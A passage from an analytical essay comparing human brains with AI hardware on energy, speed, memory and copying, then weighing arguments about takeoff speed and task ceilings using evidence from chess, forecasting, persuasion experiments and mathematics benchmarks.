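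Machines can also put more energy into a hard question than into an easy one, whereas a person's brain draws nearly the same power for both. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) measured language models on Nvidia's B200 chips and found that answers to reasoning problems took 4,625 J on average, 25 times as much as conversational replies. Much of the difference comes from length, because a model reasons by writing out intermediate steps in tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token takes energy. A machine with spare power can also make a thousand attempts at a problem at once and keep the best one. That helps most when a correct answer is easy to recognise, as when a computer program passes its tests.

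### Speed

Yudkowsky and Soares estimate from the switching speed of transistors that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person. They allow 1,000 sequential transistor operations for each spike. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?* they justify this number by imagining a spike whose strength changes along its route through 999 interactions, each dependent on the one before. This is generous for carrying a spike, but it leaves out the work of deciding whether the neuron should fire. They acknowledge this, and say they would be surprised if the decision needed well over 1,000 further sequential steps. If it needed another 1,000, the machine would still be 5,000 times faster than a brain.

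They offer the figure to illustrate what physics permits, not to predict what any particular machine will do, and it works well for that purpose. Power would not prevent a 10,000-fold speedup either. A brain running that much faster at the same efficiency would draw 200 kW. At a hundredth of the efficiency it would draw 20 MW, about 2% of New Carlisle's capacity.

Distance is a tighter constraint. A signal moving at 30 metres per second takes 5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 cm wide. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, so it crosses a data centre a kilometre wide in 5 microseconds. That crossing is only 1,000 times faster, although the signal moves almost 7 million times faster. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a person, with the same number of crossings per thought, could be no more than about 100 metres wide. Larger machines would have to do more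 of their work locally, as large brains do.

### Memory

Cannell objects that a machine can't use its fast transistors to think quickly, because it has to fetch its knowledge from memory first. A synapse stores its own weight, but a graphics processor (GPU) keeps its weights in separate memory chips and has to move them to the circuits that do the arithmetic.

Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's long-term memory holds 59 to 590 terabytes (TB), assuming 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each store 4.7 bits. A terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and the largest memory among the 170 chips was 288 GB, so a network of the brain's size would fill 200 to 2,000 of them. Cannell's figure from several years earlier, about 1,000 GPUs, falls within this range.

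He argues that 1,000 GPUs would run about 1,000 copies of such a network at the speed of a brain, and could not run one copy 1,000 times faster. The figures for Nvidia's H100 chip show why:

1. An H100 holds 80 GB and can read at most 3,300 GB of it a second.
2. If the network fills the memory and needs every weight at each step, the chip can complete no more than 3,300 ÷ 80 ≈ 41 steps a second.
3. The arithmetic for one copy takes only a small part of that time, so the chip would spend most of it waiting for weights.
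4. Once a weight has arrived, the chip can use it for many copies before fetching the next one. The extra copies therefore take little extra time.

Engineers call this batching, and it also saves energy. Olin-Ammentorp models the energy per token as

E = m + k ÷ b

where b is the number of requests the chip handles together, k is the energy needed to fetch the weights once, and m is the energy each request adds. If k is 60 times m, a request on its own uses 61m, while each of 60 requests handled together uses only 2m.

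Measurements on chips in use in 2026 support Cannell on this point. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that a single AI agent used 63 times as much energy per token as a system kept fully busy with requests. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The chips also draw power while the agent waits for its tools to finish, so the lack of batching explains only part of the difference.

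Cannell goes too far in saying that more GPUs can't make one copy faster. If engineers spread the same network over ten times as many chips, each chip has a tenth as many weights to read and finishes reading them in a tenth of the time. The gains shrink as messages between chips come to take longer than reading from memory, and the chips do far less total work than they could running many copies. His argument therefore shows that running one fast mind uses GPUs inefficiently, but it doesn't establish a physical limit on speed. He also doesn't claim that it applies to every possible kind of chip.

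Useful reasoning may not need a network as large as a brain. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 1 TB, less than a fiftieth of the lowest estimate for the brain, and would fit on four 288 GB chips. The model uses only about 32 billion of its weights for each token, so a chip that reads 3,300 GB a second could in principle fetch them 100 times a second. At that rate it would produce about 50 words a second, 15 times the speed of ordinary speech. The fastest current models already run faster than Cannell's brain-sized network would, because they are much smaller. They don't think 15 times as fast as people in every sense, though, since they often write thousands of words to solve a problem that a person solves at a glance.

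Comparing power use can also be misleading about memory. In September 2024 the largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had as much computing capacity as 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. At about 700 W each, that many H100s draw as much power as 3.5 million brains. Their fast memory adds up to 8,000 TB, equivalent to the memory of only 14 to 136 brains.

### Copying and sharing experience

Training a person takes about two decades, and nobody can copy the result, but anyone with a trained network can copy it in the time it takes to move a file. If an AI system became as good as the best living chemist, its owner could run thousands of copies the same day.

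Copies could also pool what they learn. Cannell points out that a thousand copies working at human speed gather about 83 years of experience in a month. If the copies' lessons could be combined in one network, together they would be almost as good as one learner a thousand times faster. He therefore accepts that machines could learn much faster than people, even though he denies that a single copy would think much faster.

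It is unclear how much of this advantage machines have today. In late 2025 Legg said that most models are relatively static after training and that learning over long periods is one of their weaknesses. A person can learn something on Monday and use it on Tuesday, while a typical model has to keep notes or wait for its developers to retrain it. Copies of one network also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand copies checking each other's work may miss an error that a second person with a different education would notice.

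### Does an efficient brain mean slower progress in AI?

People who study AI use "takeoff" for the period in which it goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cannell infers from the brain's efficiency that takeoff will be fairly slow:

1. Suppose brains fell short of the efficiency limit by a factor of a million. Chips that matched the brain could then go on to become a million times more efficient.
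2. At the usual rate of progress this would take about two decades, but AI systems that designed better chips might do it much faster.
3. In fact, brains are within about a factor of ten of what conventional hardware can achieve.
4. By the time chips match the brain, they will have used up most of the possible improvement.
5. AI therefore can't race far ahead of humans through better chips alone.

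The argument is sound as far as it goes, if one accepts the third step, which his critics dispute. Several of his readers replied that energy is too cheap to hold AI back. Cannell estimated that a brain-sized network would use about 1 kW per copy. At 16.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a typical price for American households, running it for a year would cost

1 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.168 ≈ $1,470.

Most companies would pay that for a competent engineer. Cannell agrees that energy is a tiny part of the cost of a human worker, and that a machine could be 1,000 times less efficient than a brain without being held back much. Chips and buildings cost more than electricity, but even a total of several times $1,470 would be far below an engineer's salary.

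He and his critics disagree more about algorithms, the methods a system uses to learn and reason. Because neurons are slow, a brain has to finish a quick thought in perhaps a hundred steps, so it relies on doing many things at once. Steven Byrnes and others have suggested that there may be much more efficient methods that need thousands of steps in sequence, which a computer could use but evolution could not have found. For example, a computer that must find the sine of an angle in two steps needs an enormous table of answers stored in advance. With 200 steps, it can calculate the sine from a short formula and needs hardly any memory.

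Cannell replies that parallel methods usually save energy because they keep computing close to memory. He also says the current limit on AI is a lack of knowledge about algorithms. If so, better algorithms could bring further progress after machines match humans, even if chips have little room to improve.

Recent evidence favours the critics. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI energy use, cites Google's report that the energy used by its median text prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. The figure is the company's own, and using less energy per prompt doesn't mean reasoning better. But chips didn't become 33 times more efficient in that year, so most of the gain must have come from better software, smaller models and fuller use of the machines.

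Developers can also build larger data centres. The computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Electricity supply limits this growth. Based on figures in Bahi's paper, AI servers will draw about 20 GW on average in 2026. The world uses roughly 3,200 GW, so AI could use about 160 times as much power before it consumed all the electricity people now generate. If both chips and algorithms stopped improving, Cannell's slower takeoff would become much more plausible.

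### The claim that energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, go much further than Cannell. They argue that a machine much more intelligent than humans would need more energy than any country can supply, at least with current kinds of chip. They estimate its power with a formula they call the Erasi equation:

E = E_brain × f × G × s

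E_brain is the power of one human brain, assumed to be 12 W, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must match, assumed to be 8 billion, the world's population. Finally, s is how far the machine must surpass them, set at 3 because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

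They get f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail:

1. A supercomputer drew 270 kW to simulate 10 million neurons.
2. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 GW.
3. They state that this is 9 × 10⁸ times as much power as a brain uses.
4. The simulation also ran about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Correcting for this gives f = 2.7 × 10¹³.

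The result is

12 × 2.7 × 10¹³ × 8 × 10⁹ × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁴ W,

or about 2% of the total output of the Sun. If the machine had to surpass only one person, it would need 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W, some 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The third step contains an arithmetical error, because 2.7 GW divided by 12 W is 2.25 × 10⁸. Correcting it lowers both results by a factor of four but does not change the conclusion. The more important problem is that the calculation uses a detailed biological simulation to measure how efficiently computers think. The Blue Brain software calculates the electrical behaviour of individual neurons and much of their chemistry, which a machine does not need to do in order to reason. Similarly, simulating every gear in a mechanical calculator would be a very slow way to add two numbers.

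Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insist that it must do as much computation as the brain, and they doubt that simplified neurons would be enough. They say that leaving out the biological detail might improve efficiency by a factor of 1,000 without solving the problem. Yet with that improvement and the corrected division, surpassing one person would take about 240 GW, a fifth of American generating capacity.

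Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing give much lower values. On H100s, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s takes roughly 714 W:

| Basis for the estimate | Three times one person | Three times 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed simulation, as published | 9.7 × 10¹⁴ W | 7.8 × 10²⁴ W |
| Detailed simulation, with the division corrected | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ W | 1.9 × 10²⁴ W |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s on H100s | 2.1 GW | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ W |
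| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on H100s | 2.1 kW | 17,000 GW |

Carlsmith considers 10²¹ FLOP/s very likely to be enough to match a brain. Even if matching a brain takes that much, a machine with three times the brain's computing would need about as much power as Microsoft's data centre in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

The assumed group size still matters. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, surpassing all of humanity would take about five times as much electricity as the world now uses. But most human thought goes into activities such as cooking, driving and gossip, and many people think about the same problem at once. A machine could therefore surpass every human institution at science without matching the total thinking of 8 billion people.

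Systems running in 2026 provide a direct test of this estimate. If f were 2.7 × 10¹³, a computer would need 324 TWh to do an hour of one person's thinking. Bahi cites a projection of 565 TWh for all the world's data centres in 2026, which would be enough for less than two hours of human thought. In fact, they carry out enormous numbers of coding, writing and research tasks that would take people far longer than two hours in total. Stiefel and Coggan don't count success in limited fields as evidence of human-level intelligence, and they could fairly say that no existing system has the full range of human abilities. But their energy estimate is still wrong by many orders of magnitude for the intellectual work that machines already do.

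### Energy for each finished task

A fairer way to compare efficiency is by the energy a person and a machine use to finish the same work. Bahi collected 134 published estimates of AI energy use and adjusted them to include the whole server and the building's cooling. The adjusted estimates exclude training the model and manufacturing the chips. The table shows how long a person could work on the same energy, counting either the brain alone at 15 W or the whole body at about 100 W.

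| Work done by AI | Energy | Brain alone | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1.4 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Answer that needs reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 19 minutes | 2.8 minutes |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 Wh | 10 hours | 1.5 hours |
| A developer's daily use of coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 143 hours | 21.5 hours |

The machine uses less energy if a person would take longer than the time in the table. Few people could write a good paragraph in 1.4 minutes, so a model probably uses less energy than a brain to write a short answer. Olin-Ammentorp reached a similar result using speaking speed. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a brain running at 20 W uses about 6 J per word. The 12 language models in the comparison used less, though that advantage depends on batching.

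Agents compare less well with the brain. A coding task that uses 150 Wh saves energy only if it replaces more than ten hours of human thought. The figures for agents are the weakest in the database because they come from the records of two users. Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy a model uses to reprocess the earlier parts of a long task, which greatly affects the total.

For a larger project, *ChemE-as-Code* (2026) estimates that AI agents used 6 to 116 kWh to design an ammonia plant, again excluding the energy used for training. That much energy could run an engineer's brain for 400 to 7,700 hours, or the engineer's whole body for 60 to 1,160 hours. A team might well spend that many hours on a plant design, so neither the agents nor the engineers clearly use less energy.

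Studies disagree even about whether humans or AI produce lower carbon emissions. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) compared AI with human writers and illustrators. Patterson's summary of the results, *The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating are Lower for AI*, reports that AI emitted 130 to 1,500 times less per page of text and 310 to 2,900 times less per image. The study attributed to the human writer a share of a person's entire annual emissions, including travel and heating, so the result is weak evidence about the efficiency of brains. *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (2025) found the opposite for programming problems: working with a language model produced about 33 times the emissions of working without one.

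Including the energy used for training changes the comparison again. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised this at an event in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 and drew criticism for it, according to *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026). "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, mentioning 20 years of food and then the evolution of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*, 2026). He thought the fair comparison was the energy each uses to answer a question once trained, and that AI had probably caught up with humans by that measure.

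Sam Altman is probably right about short answers, though he did not explain how OpenAI measured the 0.34 Wh he gave for an average ChatGPT query in 2025. The evidence on long tasks is too weak to tell whether he is right.

A twenty-year upbringing at 100 W takes about 17.5 MWh, or about 220 Wh for each hour of an 80,000-hour career. Food during the career, including evenings and weekends, adds about 440 Wh per working hour. An hour of human work uses 15 Wh counting only the brain, 100 Wh counting the whole body, and 660 Wh counting upbringing and rest as well. On the last basis, a 150 Wh coding task uses as much energy as 14 minutes of a person's work.

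Training also adds to the machine's energy use. Olin-Ammentorp calculates that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion weights, a small one by current standards. Running a 1,000 MW data centre at full power for 90 days to train one model would use 2.2 TWh, enough energy to raise more than 120,000 people to the age of 20. But every copy of the model shares that training, so the training energy per task could be small if people used the model billions of times.

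Altman's point about evolution doesn't favour either side. Language models learn from what people have written, so if we count the energy our ancestors used as part of the energy needed to produce a human mind, we have to count it for a model too.

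## Where better thinking stops improving results

More power, speed and memory improve a machine's results only if the task leaves room for improvement. Some sceptics think people are already close to the task ceiling, or best possible result, on many important tasks, so a much better thinker would do only slightly better.

### How task ceilings arise

Skill at a game has a ceiling because no one can play better than perfectly. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had solved checkers, or draughts, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They calculated the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until the two calculations met. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) uses checkers as an example of a problem where no further improvement is possible.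 Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, lost fewer than ten games in about 45 years, so he was very near the ceiling before the game was solved.

Chance and missing information limit forecasters. The usual measure of a forecast is its Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. Suppose the best estimate anyone could make from the available information is a probability of q. A forecaster who says p can expect a score of

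(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Better thinking can reduce the first term to zero but has no effect on the second. If q is 0.7, someone who says 0.6 can expect a score of 0.22, and a perfect forecaster can expect 0.21. More information, such as a new opinion poll, could lower the second term.

In chaotic systems, small errors grow exponentially. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, starting with measurements ten times as accurate extends the forecast by

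2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 days,

and the next tenfold improvement adds only another 6.6 days. Real weather is harder still, because errors in small features such as single clouds grow much faster. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this puts a fixed limit on detailed forecasts, usually estimated at about two weeks. A limit on prediction need not be a limit on control, though. Nobody can predict the swings of a double pendulum for long, but a motor with a fairly simple program can hold one upright.

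Some problems have exact answers that take too much work to find. Suppose a company wants the shortest route through n towns and uses a method whose work grows as 2ⁿ. Each extra town doubles the work, so a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more towns. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) argues that even exponential progress in AI is not enough to solve problems like this. It adds that some problems are undecidable, which means no method can solve every case.

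However, the exponential growth is the worst case. In 2006 researchers used a program that exploited patterns in the layout of a computer chip to find a route through 85,900 points on it and prove that the route was the shortest. This would have been infeasible if the work had doubled with each point. Walsh accepts that shortcuts often work, but points out that for some problems even a good approximate answer is too hard to compute.

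### Diminishing returns from computing

The prediction errors of language models show how a ceiling looks in data. Researchers often describe them with the formula

L(C) = aC^(−b) + L₀

where C is the computing used for training and L is the average error in predicting the next token. The constants a and b determine how fast the error falls, and L₀ is the part that no amount of computing removes. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated L₀ at 1.69 for their collection of text, and their results imply a b of about 0.15.

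Suppose a model's error is 1.99, which is 0.30 above the minimum. Ten times as much computing would lower it to

1.69 + 0.30 × 10^(−0.15) ≈ 1.90.

A second tenfold increase would lower the error to 1.84. This second increase requires ten times as much extra computing as the first and lowers the error about two-thirds as much. Even a 52-million-fold increase, the ratio of New Carlisle's power to a brain's, would lower the error only to 1.71, a fall of 14%. The earlier formula from Kaplan and colleagues had no L₀, so it gave a fall of 59% for the same increase.

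This is a limit on predicting text. No reader, however intelligent, can work out the next word from "my sister is called". A small fall in the average error can accompany a large gain in ability. To predict the last line of a long calculation, a model has to get the calculation right, but such lines are so rare that getting all of them right would barely change the average. The estimate of L₀ is also uncertain because it comes from extending a curve beyond the data. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the curve in 2024, they got about 1.82.

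### The case for nearby limits

Walsh expects machines to become more intelligent than people. When he wrote in 2016, he thought this was 30 or 40 years away. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow exponentially, because improvements usually become harder to find. A system could improve itself forever and still stay below a fixed level. For example, if its first gain is half its starting level and each later gain is half the previous one, it never does more than double its intelligence:

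1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

Yampolskiy replies that gains can shrink without the total having a limit, as in

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞.

This is correct, but the second series grows so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10 and about 270 million to pass 20. A machine that improved at that rate would seem to have stopped improving. Neither series comes from measurements of AI systems. Diminishing returns are compatible with a nearby limit, a distant one or none, depending on how quickly the gains shrink.

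Walsh also expects intelligence to have limits of its own, as other complex phenomena do. He compares them with Dunbar's number, the 100 to 250 stable relationships people can supposedly maintain. He sees no reason to think humans are at or near such a limit, but little reason to think it must be far above us. Yampolskiy answers that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice. This is persuasive for the physical limits on computing, since data centres use so much more power than brains, but less so for limits that come from the problems themselves. Yampolskiy had also made several of Walsh's arguments in earlier work.

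François Chollet argued in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that the environment, rather than the brain, is currently the bottleneck, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation, according to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. History gives this view good support. People 20,000 years ago had brains at least as large as ours, but someone with von Neumann's brain would then have had no mathematics to learn and no journals to publish in. On this view, a much better brain in today's world would soon need better instruments, colleagues and data to achieve more.

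But the environment can't be the only bottleneck, because a chimpanzee raised among people doesn't learn physics. Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower with "almost supernatural capabilities". In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answered that this is a good description of how humans look to a chimpanzee.

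Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Aaronson objected that the theorem is trivial because it concerns random problems, on which no method can beat trying every answer. The problems people care about have patterns, and a better thinker can find more of those patterns.

In a later post, quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet goes further and describes intelligence as a "conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". A system is more intelligent if it needs less experience to learn to handle new situations. Chollet compares improving this ratio to making a ball rounder, which soon makes little difference, and Towell reads him as saying that humans are already close to the optimum. Machines would still have more speed and memory, but Chollet thinks people can get most of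 these advantages from tools.

Towell replies that people can store 500 variables in a notebook but still can't consider them all together. His example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins from interactions among all their parts. People with computers had failed to do this reliably for decades. This is a good example of a human limit that notebooks don't remove, but it is weaker evidence against Chollet's claim about learning from little experience, because AlphaFold learned from a very large number of protein structures that people had worked out in laboratories.

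Nobody has measured how close humans are to Chollet's optimum. Even if they are close, a machine that learned no more from each example than a person does could know far more after seeing a million times as many.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most testable case for such a limit in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. But they argue that chess is a misleading example, because machines beat humans at it mainly through speed, which doesn't matter in most work. They think most of the error that trained people still make on many other tasks is unavoidable.

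Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also argue that science might not speed up in proportion to thinking, because new knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and societies won't allow many more of them just because a machine can design them faster.

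### Are human minds already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who could come to understand anything that can be explained. A computer with a small set of basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory, so no other kind of computer can solve problems that it can't. Deutsch thinks human creativity is universal in a similar way. If so, no mind could be as far above ours as ours are above those of chimpanzees. Another mind might think faster or remember more, but people could catch up with the help of machines.

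In late 2025 the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, then leaving Meta, called its generality an illusion. He pointed to chess, which people play badly because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but considered the brain an approximate Turing machine, an idealised computer that could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He was more impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess than by how well they play it.

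LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the argument the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They reply to Hassabis that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite.

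A brain could learn almost none of the possible rules for turning 60 yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. The highest estimate of the brain's memory given earlier, 590 TB, is about 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the memory can be in at most 2^(5 × 10¹⁵) different states, while there are about 2^(10¹⁸) possible rules. But this count doesn't show how well people do on problems that matter, because nearly all of the rules are random lists with no pattern worth learning, and with 80 inputs even all the world's data centres together could learn almost none of them.

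Hassabis's "enough time and memory" allows for enormous differences in practice. With enough paper, a person could run Kimi K2, the language model described earlier, by hand. The model uses about 32 billion weights for each token, so at ten seconds per multiplication and without sleep,

32 × 10⁹ × 10 s = 3.2 × 10¹¹ s ≈ 10,000 years,

and that would produce a single token. Errors are another problem. Someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). People can check their work, but checking takes time too.

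Deutsch could accept all this, since he claims only that no explanation is permanently beyond us. Universality in his sense has been proved for computers, given unlimited memory, but not for human understanding. Even if he is right about people, a machine that found in a week what would take people a thousand years to find would be far ahead of them for all practical purposes.

### Chess

Chess ratings give a fairly direct measure of the gap between people and machines. The Elo system predicts a player's average score per game, counting a draw as half a point, from the rating difference D:

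expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Carlsen's peak rating of 2,882 is the highest any person has reached, and the best programs are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists. A gap of about 720 implies that Carlsen at his best would score fewer than two points in 100 games against them. Programs get their ratings mostly by playing each other, so the two scales don't match exactly, but nobody doubts that the gap is very large.

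Machines don't need much power to play chess this well. In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, a program running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine and a half points out of ten. Its performance rating was about 2,900, above Carlsen's later peak rating, and the phone drew at most a few watts. The brain is therefore far from both the efficiency limit and the performance ceiling at chess.

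Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation that machines win because of speed is only partly right. Searching ahead helps machines a great deal, but researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that a neural network reached grandmaster level in fast online chess without it. The network had learned to judge positions well, which is much closer than speed to what people mean by understanding.

No one knows how far the best chess programs are from perfect play. They draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers give them unbalanced openings to produce decisive games. This suggests that they are near the limit of how well any player can avoid losing, which puts the best humans at least several hundred rating points below that limit.

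### Forecasting

The sceptics' best evidence so far comes from forecasting. The main test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which people and AI systems estimate the probabilities of future events. According to Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and others come from databases on subjects such as conflicts and share prices. Scores run from 0 to 100, adjusted for difficulty, and an uninformed guess gets 50. The human standard is the median of a group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In 2024 they clearly beat the best language model on a sample of 200 questions.

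Superforecasters' lead over AI models has mostly gone. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that the results fit models matching superforecasters better than models outperforming them. The superforecaster median still ranked first that month with 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, although several models were close behind.

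Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out a serious weakness in the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer new questions. The institute estimates how the same people would do on today's questions, and acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. A few months before the parity claim, its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported Brier scores on market questions of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI.

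Earlier claims of parity had other problems. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111, but only on questions whose outcomes were already known, so its web searches could have revealed the answers. The difference was also too small to mean much.

On market questions, forecasters can see the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than that price, and that none had reliably beaten it after correction for the number of tests. Those 442 would have done better by copying the price.

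This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is little room for improvement, but doesn't confirm it. Two forecasters can have equal scores because neither can improve further, or because one is still improving and has just caught up with the other. Good Judgment's figures imply that a ForecastBench score is 100 × (1 − √Brier), so 69.3 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.094. A perfect forecaster would get almost exactly that score if the available information never justified more than about 90% confidence. If it justified 98% confidence, they would get a Brier score of about 0.02, or 86 on ForecastBench, and superforecasters would still have a lot of room to improve. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. If AI scores keep rising well beyond those of a new group of superforecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction will have failed.

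### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to the sceptics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

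The human persuaders were unusually good. Some had won places through a tournament of 1,154 people. Another 56 were elite debaters, including four world champions. These debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Most later returned after roughly eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

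| Persuader | Extra agreement compared with control |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 points |
| AI without limits | about 13 to 14 points |

None of the 275 human persuaders reliably did better than the AI, and the best of them scored an estimated 4 points lower. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

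Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it could provide. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write them, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead over the coached group disappeared. Speed therefore matters in a task where Narayanan and Kapoor thought humans were near the limit. At the same speed and length, the AI argued no better than the best people, as one would expect if both were close to the limit of how well anyone can argue in a short message. The result could also mean that current models are no better than debaters at choosing what to say.

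*AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. This is too strong for persuasion, because the prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Changing one's mind about a policy doesn't require that, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that people often give to charity voluntarily. The experiments do undermine their broader claim that trained people are nearly as persuasive as possible, at least in text. The gap between people and AI could be smaller face to face, where people can speak much faster than they type and can use tone and expression.

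### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest section, Tier 4, contains research-level problems written by specialists. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI system solved about 5% when Epoch AI introduced the section in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, then solved the only problem in the set that no AI had solved before.

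A single mathematician probably couldn't match that in a reasonable time, because the problems come from many specialities. The closest human comparison is from 2025, when Epoch AI gave teams of four or five people four and a half hours to work on a selection of easier problems. The average team solved about 19%, and all the teams together solved about 35%. More time would have helped, so these scores are well below the best that people could do.

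Tier 4 can't show how much better than people a machine could become at mathematics. Every problem needed a known answer, so each was within reach of at least one person. A system that barely solves all 43 gets the same score as one that could solve them in a second and also answer open questions. When scores stop rising at 100%, systems may still be able to get much better at mathematics in ways the test can't measure. Tests can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so a perfect score on the original set would have been meaningless.

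This limit does not apply to open problems. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and AI systems have solved several since late 2025, although some announced solutions turned out to be in old papers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check line by line, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. If most of the results are correct, people were far from proving everything that can be proved. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of progress, though, because one important theorem can be worth more than hundreds of minor ones.

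ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with something new, using small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reported a best AI score of 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. Six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

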